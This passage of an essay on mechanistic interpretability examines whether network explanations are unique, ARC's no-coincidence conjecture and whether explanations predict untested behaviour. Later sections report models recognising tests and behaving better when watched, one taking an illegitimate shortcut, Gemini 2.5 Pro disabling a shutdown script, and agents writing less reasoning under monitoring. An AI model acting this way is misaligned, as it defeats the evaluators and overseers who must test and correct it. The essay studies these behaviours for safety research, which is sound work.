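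Accounts can also be compatible because they describe different levels of detail. "It outputs the larger number" and "it adds the excess to y" are both true of the toy network. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude this by comparing only explanations with the same goal and the same kind of simplification. Yet some of the conflicts they found arose because units with three levels had to be described as if they had two. In the permutation networks, the observations about matrices and cosets turned out to be compatible, but the two original algorithms were not.

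Méloux and colleagues also consider a more practical reply, that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. Prediction and control may be enough for an engineer, but accepting this reply means giving up the disputed claim that passing the tests reveals why the behaviour occurs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold the opposite view, that each network has exactly one ideal explanation of its behaviour on a given range of inputs. They adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They argue that networks that do well on new cases probably contain structure that corresponds to the world. In their view, if an account correctly predicts such a network's activations at every layer and how those activations respond to interventions, it would be a miracle if the account had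 not roughly captured that structure.

This is a reason to think that a successful account is roughly right, but not that only one account can succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the explanation is unique, but don't argue for uniqueness separately. It is true in a trivial sense, since the weights and the input fix a single sequence of arithmetic. The dispute is about whether there is also one correct way to summarise that arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a particular person depends on what that person already understands, what they want to do and how much precision they need. These different explanations are consistent with there being one ideal explanation only if they are all simplifications of it.

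### What would settle the matter

*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, November 2026) narrows the possibilities for permutation networks before training starts. "Grokking" is the sudden, late improvement on new cases that the modular-addition network also showed. A permutation network stores each permutation as a list of numbers, and Jeong and colleagues used the task's symmetry to work out which patterns should appear in those numbers after training. For five objects, the theory leaves two equally small candidates, each occupying 16 of 120 dimensions.

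All twenty networks moved towards the same candidate during training. By the end, it typically accounted for about 90 per cent of the stored values (measured by their squares), up from 13 per cent at the start. Confining the values to it from the beginning cut the median time to generalise from 64,050 training steps to 150. However, a modest push at the start could make a network settle on the other candidate.

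This prediction is harder to fit after the fact than an alignment map because it comes from the task rather than the trained network. But it concerns where the network stores information, not how the network uses it, so the matrix, coset and unified accounts can all be consistent with the same 16 dimensions. The method also works only for tasks with a known algebraic structure.

A more decisive experiment would combine these methods on a network small enough for researchers to list every candidate account. Each account would have to match the network at every layer, using maps that also work on new inputs and fail on untrained networks. It would also have to predict what happens when researchers set combinations of values that never occur in normal use. If two of the remaining accounts predicted different results for an intervention, the researchers could carry it out and rule out at least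 one.

If the remaining accounts predicted the same result for every intervention, they would also imply that the behaviour depends on the same things, at least in James Woodward's sense. They would then differ only in wording or detail, which would support Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view for that network. A sceptic who still saw rival explanations would have to say what a reason includes besides what the behaviour depends on. Lange would have an answer, since he thinks one derivation can show that a result comes from a symmetry that another derivation leaves hidden. In a large language model, though, researchers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible interventions, so incompatible accounts could remain because nobody has run the test that would separate them.

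## Whether every behaviour has an explanation, and whether people must be able to grasp it

Thousands of accounts may fit one small network, but a behaviour could have no explanation beyond a list of what the network does on each input, or it could have one that no person can follow. People who doubt that a behaviour could lack an explanation often appeal to an idea from mathematics that very surprising patterns always have a reason.

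### The no-coincidence principle

According to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, "if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics ..." The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) illustrates this with the digits of π. At the time, nobody had proved that each digit appears equally often in the long run, but mathematicians believed it. A million random digits would typically contain within about 300 of 100,000 threes. If the first million digits of π contained 110,000 threes, there would have to be an explanation for the excess, though perhaps not a proof. Mathematicians see no reason for an excess, so they don't expect one.

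Some apparently outrageous coincidences do occur. Apart from 2, every prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. If we count the primes of each kind up to a given number, those with remainder 3 are usually ahead, though one might expect neither kind to lead for long. Below 100 they lead by 13 to 11, and they don't fall behind until 26,861. Roughly, this is because the two remainders balance in a count that also includes the squares of primes, each counted as half. Odd squares such as 9 and 25 always leave remainder 1, so the primes with remainder 1 have to be slightly scarcer. In 2025, the only proof of the pattern assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians had an explanation for the pattern that they had not yet confirmed.

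The principle doesn't cover small coincidences. Hilton points out that ten bits can pick out any one of about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of happening, around ten will happen, and none of the ten needs a reason. The repeated 1828 in e is probably a coincidence of this kind. The chance that four particular digits repeat the previous four is 1 in 10,000. But someone who looked for a hundred such patterns in each of ten famous numbers would have about a 1 in 10 chance of finding one.

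### A version for circuits

Gowers's principle is hard to test because it doesn't define "outrageous" or "reason". ARC therefore proposed a precise version about reversible circuits, which turn a string of bits into another of the same length and never give the same output for two different inputs. In ARC's version, the strings have 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

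For a circuit to have the property when n is 1, the four inputs that end in 0 (000, 010, 100 and 110) must all give outputs that end in 1. One in 70 of the possible ways to match inputs with outputs does this. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also does. A random matching should produce about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of it producing none is around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have the property, such as one that flips every bit and so always turns ten final zeros into ten ones.

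ARC's conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a structure that someone could point out in a short note. More exactly, there is a checking program that reads a circuit and a note, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some note makes the program accept.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no note does.

Neither the length of the note nor the program's running time can grow faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. For the circuit that flips every bit, the note could be "every bit passes through one NOT gate".

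ARC chose this property because simpler ones made the conjecture trivial. It first considered circuits with a single output that is always 1, but a program could recognise those without any note by running them on a few random inputs. Many random circuits also give the same output every time, so the coincidence wouldn't be outrageous. In the reversible version, sampling is useless when n is large. If n is 100, it would take around 10³⁰ runs to find an exception in a typical random circuit.

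The note also doesn't have to be a proof. If the program had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that equality, which would mean that every true statement of this kind has a short proof.

ARC's program may instead accept some circuits by mistake. Suppose n is 10 and a circuit leaves the first ten bits unchanged but scrambles the other 20 with no visible pattern. Only 1,024 different cases then matter, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of breaking the rule, so the chance that none does is about 37 per cent. The program has to accept the circuits that happen to follow the rule, so it must accept them on the basis of the note "the first ten bits don't change". It will then also accept similar circuits that break the rule. For the circuits that follow it, the note accounts for almost all of the coincidence,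 and the rest has no explanation.

There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. Neyman, a researcher at ARC, says that small circuits with the property had very obvious structure, but one would expect that of small circuits. ARC also suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove the conjecture even if it is true, because they can't rule out a circuit that has the property by chance.

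The conjecture would also be hard to refute. Anyone offering a large circuit as a counterexample would have to show that it has the property, and a short proof of that would itself be a reason. Neyman notes that one could instead show that every checking program misses some circuit, without producing the circuit. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that a slightly weakened form implies much stronger ones, given one further plausible assumption. If that assumption holds, refuting any of the stronger forms would also refute the weakened one. ARC says a refutation might make it lose faith in the idea that networks are explainable.

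### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano described ARC's plan as resting on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers "very likely to be true". The second is that finding such explanations for neural networks is tractable, which he gives less than 50-50 odds.

Christiano argues for the first bet from past experience with surprising results. For example, simulated billiard balls may gather on one side of the table, or a search method expected to work 1 per cent of the time may work 99 per cent of the time. He says people have eventually understood essentially every such result well enough to predict it approximately from how the system works. Networks are the exception so far. He could measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but he couldn't predict the rate by analysing the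 model. He thinks this is only because networks are more complex than other computations.

The track record may look better than it should, because people tend to pursue and remember the puzzles they can solve. Chess may be an exception. By working backwards from checkmate, programs have established the result of every position with seven pieces or fewer. In one of these positions, the winning side needs more than 500 moves, and strong players can see no plan in most of them. A defender of the principle could answer that there are hundreds of trillions of such positions, so a few extreme ones need no special reason. That is a fair answer, but it means the first bet covers less than it seems to. Much of what a network does on particular inputs could be inexplicable in the same way.

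The second bet is that finding explanations won't take much more effort than training. Mathematicians discovered and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Training now finds far more complex behaviours automatically, and Christiano hopes that a similar automatic search could find their explanations.

This can't be true of every network if the search begins only when training is over. Someone could build a network that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of a certain 1,000-digit number. The builder, who multiplied two primes to get the number, knows when this will happen, but anyone else would have to factorise it. ARC allows for such cases in one version of its matching sampling principle, the conjecture that deduction can always do as well as sampling. In that version, the explaining program gets the same random choices that the training program used, and about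 as much time, so it can follow the structure as training builds it. If this doubled the cost of producing a network, ARC would consider the extra expense small if it avoided a catastrophe.

### Behaviours that may come down to a list

Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. One can explain how it retrieves an answer, but the answers themselves may have nothing in common. Most such lists of answers can't be shortened much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible lists. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the possible lists has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list itself.

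ARC accepts such a list as a complete explanation. It considers a network fully understood when the surprise in the explanation, plus any surprise left over after it, is no greater than the amount of selection that went into the network. Getting 1,000 answers right by chance has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so training had to supply about 1,000 bits of selection, and a list of the answers also takes 1,000 bits. But a list longer than the network's own weights doesn't meet the standard. The networks that name the largest of four numbers have far fewer weights than their 16.8 million possible inputs, so a table of their answers would be too long to qualify.

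Arithmetic in language models seems to lie somewhere between a list and an algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the units that mattered most when models answered simple arithmetic questions. They found many separate rules of thumb, which they called a "bag of heuristics". For example, a unit might respond when one of the numbers fell within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fitted. No single rule was reliable, but together they accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

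Later findings are more encouraging. The two paths that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the rough total and one for the last digit, are also separate rules, but they are compact. A table of last digits needs only 100 entries, while there are 10,000 ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 99. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models store numbers along a helix and add them by a method like the one Nanda's team found for modular addition. One of the three, GPT-J, was also among the models in which Nikankin's team had found rules of thumb. So what looks like a loose collection of rules may follow from a shorter account. A long list of rules doesn't show that no shorter description exists, because no general method can prove that.

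### Very small networks that resist explanation

AlgZoo, whose networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights, tests the second bet at a size where failure is hard to excuse. Of the three it studied closely, which look for the second-largest number in a list, ARC considers that it has fully explained only the one with 10 weights. Its explanation involved three sets of checks:

- the signs of all ten weights, and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1 in size (14 bits)
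- which of two coefficients was larger in four of the six regions (4 bits)
- the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions (22 bits)

That makes 40 bits, enough to pick one network out of about a trillion. ARC thinks training plausibly did that much selecting. It says the same region-by-region checking wouldn't count as full understanding of a much deeper network.

ARC believes it more or less understands the network with 32 weights, and used what it had learned to write a version by hand that is 99.99 per cent accurate. In the network with 432 weights, the researchers could describe only five of the 16 units. Their handmade version uses 22 units, so the trained network can't simply be a copy of it. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described models of this size as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

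At the usual 32 bits each, 432 weights come to 13,824 bits, about as much information as 300 words of plain text. Under ARC's standard, a full explanation should be no longer than that. The failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists, so it hardly affects the first bet. It counts against the second, though ARC did most of this analysis by hand and Christiano is betting on automatic search. An automatic method that matched sampling on the 432-weight network, and on others like it, would be good evidence that he is right. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

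### Explanations that people can't read

A program might find an explanation that nobody can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope this will be rare. The strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system that has learned to explain things implicitly. They think networks that generalise have learned to do this. The weak form is that people can understand most of what is important. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, clear explanations and memory aids. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no amount of effort could translate into human terms.

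Ayonrinde and Jaburi think circuit research faces insurmountable obstacles if even the weak form is false, but they offer no argument that the weak form is true. They do suggest an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps minds of a certain kind can all understand one another in the same way.

The analogy gives the principle little support, because simulating something is much easier than understanding it. With enough time and paper, a person could work through every multiplication in a language model and still have no idea why it gave its answer. The principle is also hard to test, because it applies only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which nobody has defined. If people failed to understand a network, the principle's defenders could always say that the network was outside the class or that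 people hadn't spent long enough on it.

ARC is preparing for the case where the principle is false, because it doesn't think it safe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety. It expects a full explanation of a network to be written in a formal language, and possibly to be as long and as incomprehensible as the network itself. A program would use the explanation to answer questions about the network's outputs.

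It seems too strict to say that an account no person can grasp can't be an explanation. The two-line account of the toy network could be written in a code that only a program can read. The program could still work out what the first output would be if the difference unit held 6, or if the network subtracted the unit's value from x. On Woodward's view of explanation, the coded version explains just as much as the original. But no person could see from it why the network gives the larger number, and being able to see why was the main attraction of the keypad algebra.

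Nobody could tell whether the explanation was right by reading it, either. They could only check the program's answers, which can be good even when the explanation is wrong. In ARC's own contest, one entrant's method gave good answers because its errors cancelled out.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

People can trust a computer-checked proof without following the argument, because the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. ARC compares the checking program in its conjecture to a proof checker, but that program could accept a note about a circuit that lacks the property. An unreadable heuristic explanation therefore provides an estimate rather than the certainty of a proof, though the estimate may still be far better than anything sampling could achieve.

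Many long proofs are only partly unreadable. In 1976, Appel and Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and that none of these can occur in a smallest map needing five colours. A reader can follow that outline in a minute, but only a computer can check all the cases. An explanation of a large network might have the same form, with a readable outline and details that nobody reads.

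In September 2026, mathematicians began arguing about this in public. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* describes an 88-hour effort by thousands of AI agents. The resulting paper is 166 pages long, but according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, it contains little of the explanation mathematicians normally provide.

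Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, on Terence Tao's blog. They argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that a flood of true-or-false verdicts could harm the subject. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their complaint that companies often rush to announce solutions, which leaves no time to isolate the new methods and ideas. They wrote that these ideas will never become "fully alive" unless willing mathematicians develop them. This is an old view. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, recalls that William Thurston, also a Fields medallist, preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems.

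In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of aims. Some mathematicians value understanding mainly as a means to solving problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding, and Gowers thinks the subject has benefited from both. He agrees that people learn from working on a problem even when they fail to solve it. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, whose own gaps are both 6. He found a similar pattern for other powers. This didn't lead to a proof, but it helped him understand polynomials better when he met them later.

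Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists that standards of understanding have always changed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he mentions the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI systems produce. If understanding shared across a group counts, Explanatory Optimism becomes easier to believe, since no one person would have to grasp a whole network.

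The medallists' argument is about the purpose of mathematics, so it doesn't settle what an explanation of a network has to be. A program that correctly predicts how often a model will misbehave may satisfy someone who wants that figure, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know why the model misbehaves. The declaration also doesn't imply that a proof nobody has digested contains no explanation, because the medallists want people to have time to extract one.

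If ARC succeeds, it will also make Explanatory Optimism easier to test. When researchers fail to understand a network now, they can't tell whether the explanation is beyond them or they just haven't found it. If they had a correct explanation, they could find out how much of it people can learn to read. If several teams spent years on one and could translate only small parts of it, that would be the best evidence yet for alien concepts.

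## Whether knowing the reason predicts behaviour in untested cases

An explanation that only a program can read would still be valuable if it predicted what a network does in untested cases. Explanations that people can read should be able to do this too. A small change to the toy network shows what such a prediction involves.

Suppose someone adds a middle unit that computes x − y − 63, with negative results set to zero, and subtracts its value from the first output. In the 4,096 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 63, x never exceeds y by more than 63, so the new unit stays at zero and the altered network gives the same outputs as the original. On the pair 100, 3, however, the original outputs 100, while the altered network outputs 97 + 3 − 34 = 66, because its difference unit holds 97 and the new unit holds 34.

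Anyone who reads the new unit's weights can predict, without running the network, that it will fail whenever the first number exceeds the second by more than 63, and that it will output the second number plus 63 instead. They can also predict that it will still get (100, 90) and (3, 100) right. Someone who has seen only the 4,096 correct outputs has no reason to expect this pattern of errors.

A circuit found by ablation on those pairs would also omit the new unit, because zeroing it changes nothing on them. The two-line account would still correctly explain the tested behaviour. An account can therefore explain everything a network did in its tests but fail to predict its behaviour in untested cases, where a part that was idle may become active.

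Developers face this problem when they use tests before release to predict how a model will behave afterwards. A model that avoids harmful actions everywhere would get the same test scores as one that avoids them only when it detects a test. The difference would appear only once people started using the models.

### Models that recognise tests

Test awareness, or evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a model with this ability might try to appear benign during evaluation and behave differently once deployed.

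The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* on 2 December 2026. In it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee AI models are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

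A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure whether the thought affected behaviour in the model's system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

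In a post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. A model might behave better because it expects a grade, or worse because it thinks nothing in the scenario is real. Anthropic itself says the model's frequent suspicion that it is being tested makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict, as Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

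Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also mislead. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites the UK institute's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 72 and 11 per cent for its predecessor. A tester who relied on disclosure would have concluded that test awareness was declining. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

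Some experiments measure how a change to the prompt affects behaviour, without looking inside the model. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take an illegitimate shortcut, which it took in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment, so peralice calls it very tentative.

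Even if the result holds up, 34 per cent could be a poor forecast of how often the model cheats when it suspects nothing. Suppose the model already suspected a test in half the runs without the extra line, and cheated in 7 per cent of those. To give 34 per cent overall, it must have cheated in 61 per cent of the other half. A researcher who could read suspicion from the model's activations could separate the two groups. Counting shortcuts wouldn't be enough, and the model's written reasoning would help only if it mentioned every suspicion.

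### Looking inside a model that passed

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes how Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the new model's rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour contrary to what its developers intend) had unexpectedly dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests.

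Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore identified a pattern in the model's activations associated with test awareness and partly suppressed it. The model then showed misaligned behaviour about 8 per cent of the time on the same tests, so its perfect score had depended at least partly on recognising that it was being tested.

This goes further than finding where a behaviour is computed, because the researchers named a property that the good behaviour might depend on, changed that property and saw the behaviour change. But the account is shallow by James Woodward's standard, since it doesn't explain how the model recognises a test or how that recognition changes its choices. It couldn't predict, for example, which new scenarios the model would mistake for real use.

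The 8 per cent is also not a measured rate of misbehaviour in real use. It may be too low because the suppression was only partial, or too high if the intervention also disturbed something else the model needs to behave well. Increasing awareness as well as reducing it helps to address the second worry. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reported that removing test awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. General damage to a model could explain the increase but is much less likely to explain the decrease.

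### Predicting what further training will do

Another way to test an explanation is to change the training. The trigonometric account of modular addition explains how the finished network adds, but not why it learned to add new pairs so long after learning the training pairs. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for this delay and derived predictions from it.

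In Varma and colleagues' explanation, two circuits can both give the right answers on the training examples, one by memorising and one by a general method. Training penalises large weights, so it favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights. The general circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn, so the network memorises first and switches later.

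Which circuit is more efficient depends on the number of training examples, because a memorising circuit needs larger weights for each example it adds, whereas the general circuit works equally well for any number. In an invented example, the general circuit incurs a penalty of 100 and memorising incurs 0.05 per training example. The penalties are equal at 2,000 examples, so training favours memorising below that number and the general circuit above it.

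Varma and colleagues made two surprising predictions from this. If a network has already learned the general method, further training on a small subset of the same examples should make it return to memorising, which they called "ungrokking". If the number of examples is close to the critical value, neither circuit should fully dominate, so the network should improve late and only partially on new cases, which they called "semi-grokking". They then observed both effects. In ungrokking, networks that had been perfect on new cases became bad at them.

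Someone who knew only the network's outputs would have had little reason to expect this. Networks are known to sometimes forget one task when they train on another, but here the further training contained nothing new. The efficiency account also predicted that the change would be sharp around the critical number of examples and that the final accuracy would not depend on how heavily training penalised large weights, and a general expectation of forgetting supports neither prediction.

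This is among the clearest cases of a mechanistic account leading to a discovery. However, the discovery comes from very small networks trained on a simple mathematical task, and it concerns what happens to a network under different training, not how a finished language model will respond to an unfamiliar prompt. The account also needed more than the circuit itself, because the trigonometry doesn't imply that a network would ever stop using that circuit.

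*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues for a whole theory of training built on falsifiable, quantitative predictions like these. The theory would describe average properties of realistic networks, and would probably fail for many small or handcrafted ones. Circuit researchers have had their most complete successes with small networks. If the theory does work for realistic networks and fail for many small ones, it may be most reliable where circuits are hardest to find, and the two approaches could be combined only for networks of intermediate size.

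### What simpler methods can predict

Sceptics reply that people can often predict a model's behaviour just as well without knowing its circuits. Neel Nanda, who led the 2023 study of modular addition, has moved towards this view. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. In late 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and adopted what it calls a pragmatic approach. Researchers start from a safety goal, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

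One reason was a failed prediction. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into readable features like those in Anthropic's attribution graphs. The researchers expected a classifier built from a few such features to be more robust, and so do better on unfamiliar kinds of data, than an ordinary probe, a simple classifier that reads a property directly from the activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this prediction was mostly false.

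This is better evidence than most on either side, because the researchers stated what they expected and compared the result with a simpler method. It counts against the idea that a readable description automatically holds under new conditions. It doesn't refute the stronger claim that a full account of a computation would hold, since the features describe only what is present in the activations, not how the classifier uses them. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a goal hidden in a model.

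Even the Sonnet 4.5 case partly supports the sceptics, because researchers needed access to the model's internals but did not need a circuit. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) points out that simple steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern in the activations, was more effective there than complex methods.

In another case, the DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down once it asked for the next one. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning, without examining its internals, and concluded that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

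That explanation succeeds by the same standard as the others. The researchers identified what the behaviour depended on, changed it and got the result they expected. Months of studying the model's circuits might have led them to the same conclusion.

Newer models may be harder to explain in this way, because the method depends on written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that it is typical to have one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning text. But 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching. If a model can reach a decision without writing down its reasons, researchers will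 have to look for those reasons in its activations or do without them.

The pragmatic team also doesn't consider toy models or GPT-2 small broadly useful settings for research, because it is too easy to study quirks there that won't appear in the most advanced models. Most of the circuits that researchers understand in detail, including Nanda's own, come from such networks. Even an account that predicts everything about one of these networks might be irrelevant to a current model.

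### The case for continuing to seek full explanations

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that pragmatic researchers do the extra work of studying a model's insides and are then judged against methods that skip it. Their work is kept only if it beats those methods on a measure, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The post argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving results on the measure, because when they attempt both, they end up putting the measure first.

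The DeepMind team partly answers this objection. Its measurable tasks can include tests of understanding, such as a falsifiable prediction drawn from a hypothesis about the model. The remaining objection is about time. The team suggests checking after a few weeks whether an exploratory project has led anywhere, but an explanation of a whole network might take years to predict anything better than a probe does.

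Commenters on the DeepMind post disagreed about this too. One argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton or Darwin would have done worse if they had tried. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. Leo Gao, whose group built the weight-sparse language models, still favours the ambitious approach because he thinks deeper understanding will carry over from one model to the next.

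Paul Christiano makes the most specific argument for full explanation in *Returning to ARC*. He argues that because nobody understands why a network works, nobody knows which changes to its inputs might stop it working. If researchers knew why a model's answers were accurate in training, they could predict when its accuracy would deteriorate. For example, if they discovered that the answers were accurate because the model tells the truth whenever it believes it is in training, they could predict that its accuracy might deteriorate when it believes it is not.

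A good explanation could also help an observer detect a change as it happens. The two-line account of the toy network assumes that nothing else affects the first output. In the altered version, the new unit is at zero on all 4,096 tested pairs but at 34 on the pair (100, 3). An observer who saw that 34 would know that the assumption no longer held, even without knowing the right answer. In a real network, it is hard to decide which changes matter, because almost every new input produces activations nobody has seen before.

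Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He regards the work as a backup, since he sees only a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Someone could accept both figures and still think that most interpretability researchers should be pragmatic. Barez and colleagues list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems.

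### How to compare the two kinds of forecast

Few of these cases compare predictions from a mechanistic account with serious predictions made without one. Varma and colleagues predicted new effects, but nobody independently tried to predict them from the networks' outputs. Wang and colleagues concede that someone who didn't know the circuit could have found the sentences that misled GPT-2 small.

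A fair test would give two teams the same model, the same record of its behaviour and the same amount of computation. Both could run new experiments on its outputs, including ones like peralice's, but only one team could examine its weights and activations. Once both teams had finished, a third party would choose a set of changed conditions. Before anyone ran the model under those conditions, both teams would write down how likely it was to misbehave in each.

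The scoring should reward a team for knowing which conditions matter. Suppose the model misbehaves in one of ten conditions. The table shows scores for three forecasts, measured in bits of surprise, where lower is better.

| Forecast of misbehaviour | Surprise at the one failure | Surprise at the other nine | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in every condition | 5.6 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| 40% in every condition | 1.3 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
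| 40% in the condition that fails, 2% in the rest | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The second forecaster expected trouble but did worse than the first, who expected almost none. A team that learns from a model's activations that it is sensitive to tests may be able to make only a forecast like the second. To make the third, the team would have to know what the model takes as a sign of a test.

The comparison is harder to run when a model can tell it is being tested, because the changed conditions may also look like a test. Business Standard reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has based some evaluations on real internal transcripts to try to make them more realistic. But the company admits that its measures of test awareness are imperfect, so it can't be sure this works.

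The teams could instead register their forecasts before a model's release and compare them with records of its use. If one team predicted misbehaviour in 8 per cent of cases and the other predicted none, 100 records could be enough to distinguish between the forecasts. At a true rate of 8 per cent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 independent cases is about 1 in 4,000. The records would have to come from situations that gave the model the same incentives to misbehave as the tests did, and ordinary users may rarely create such situations. Someone would also have to recognise the misbehaviour, and a model that hid it from testers might also hide it from the people reviewing the records.
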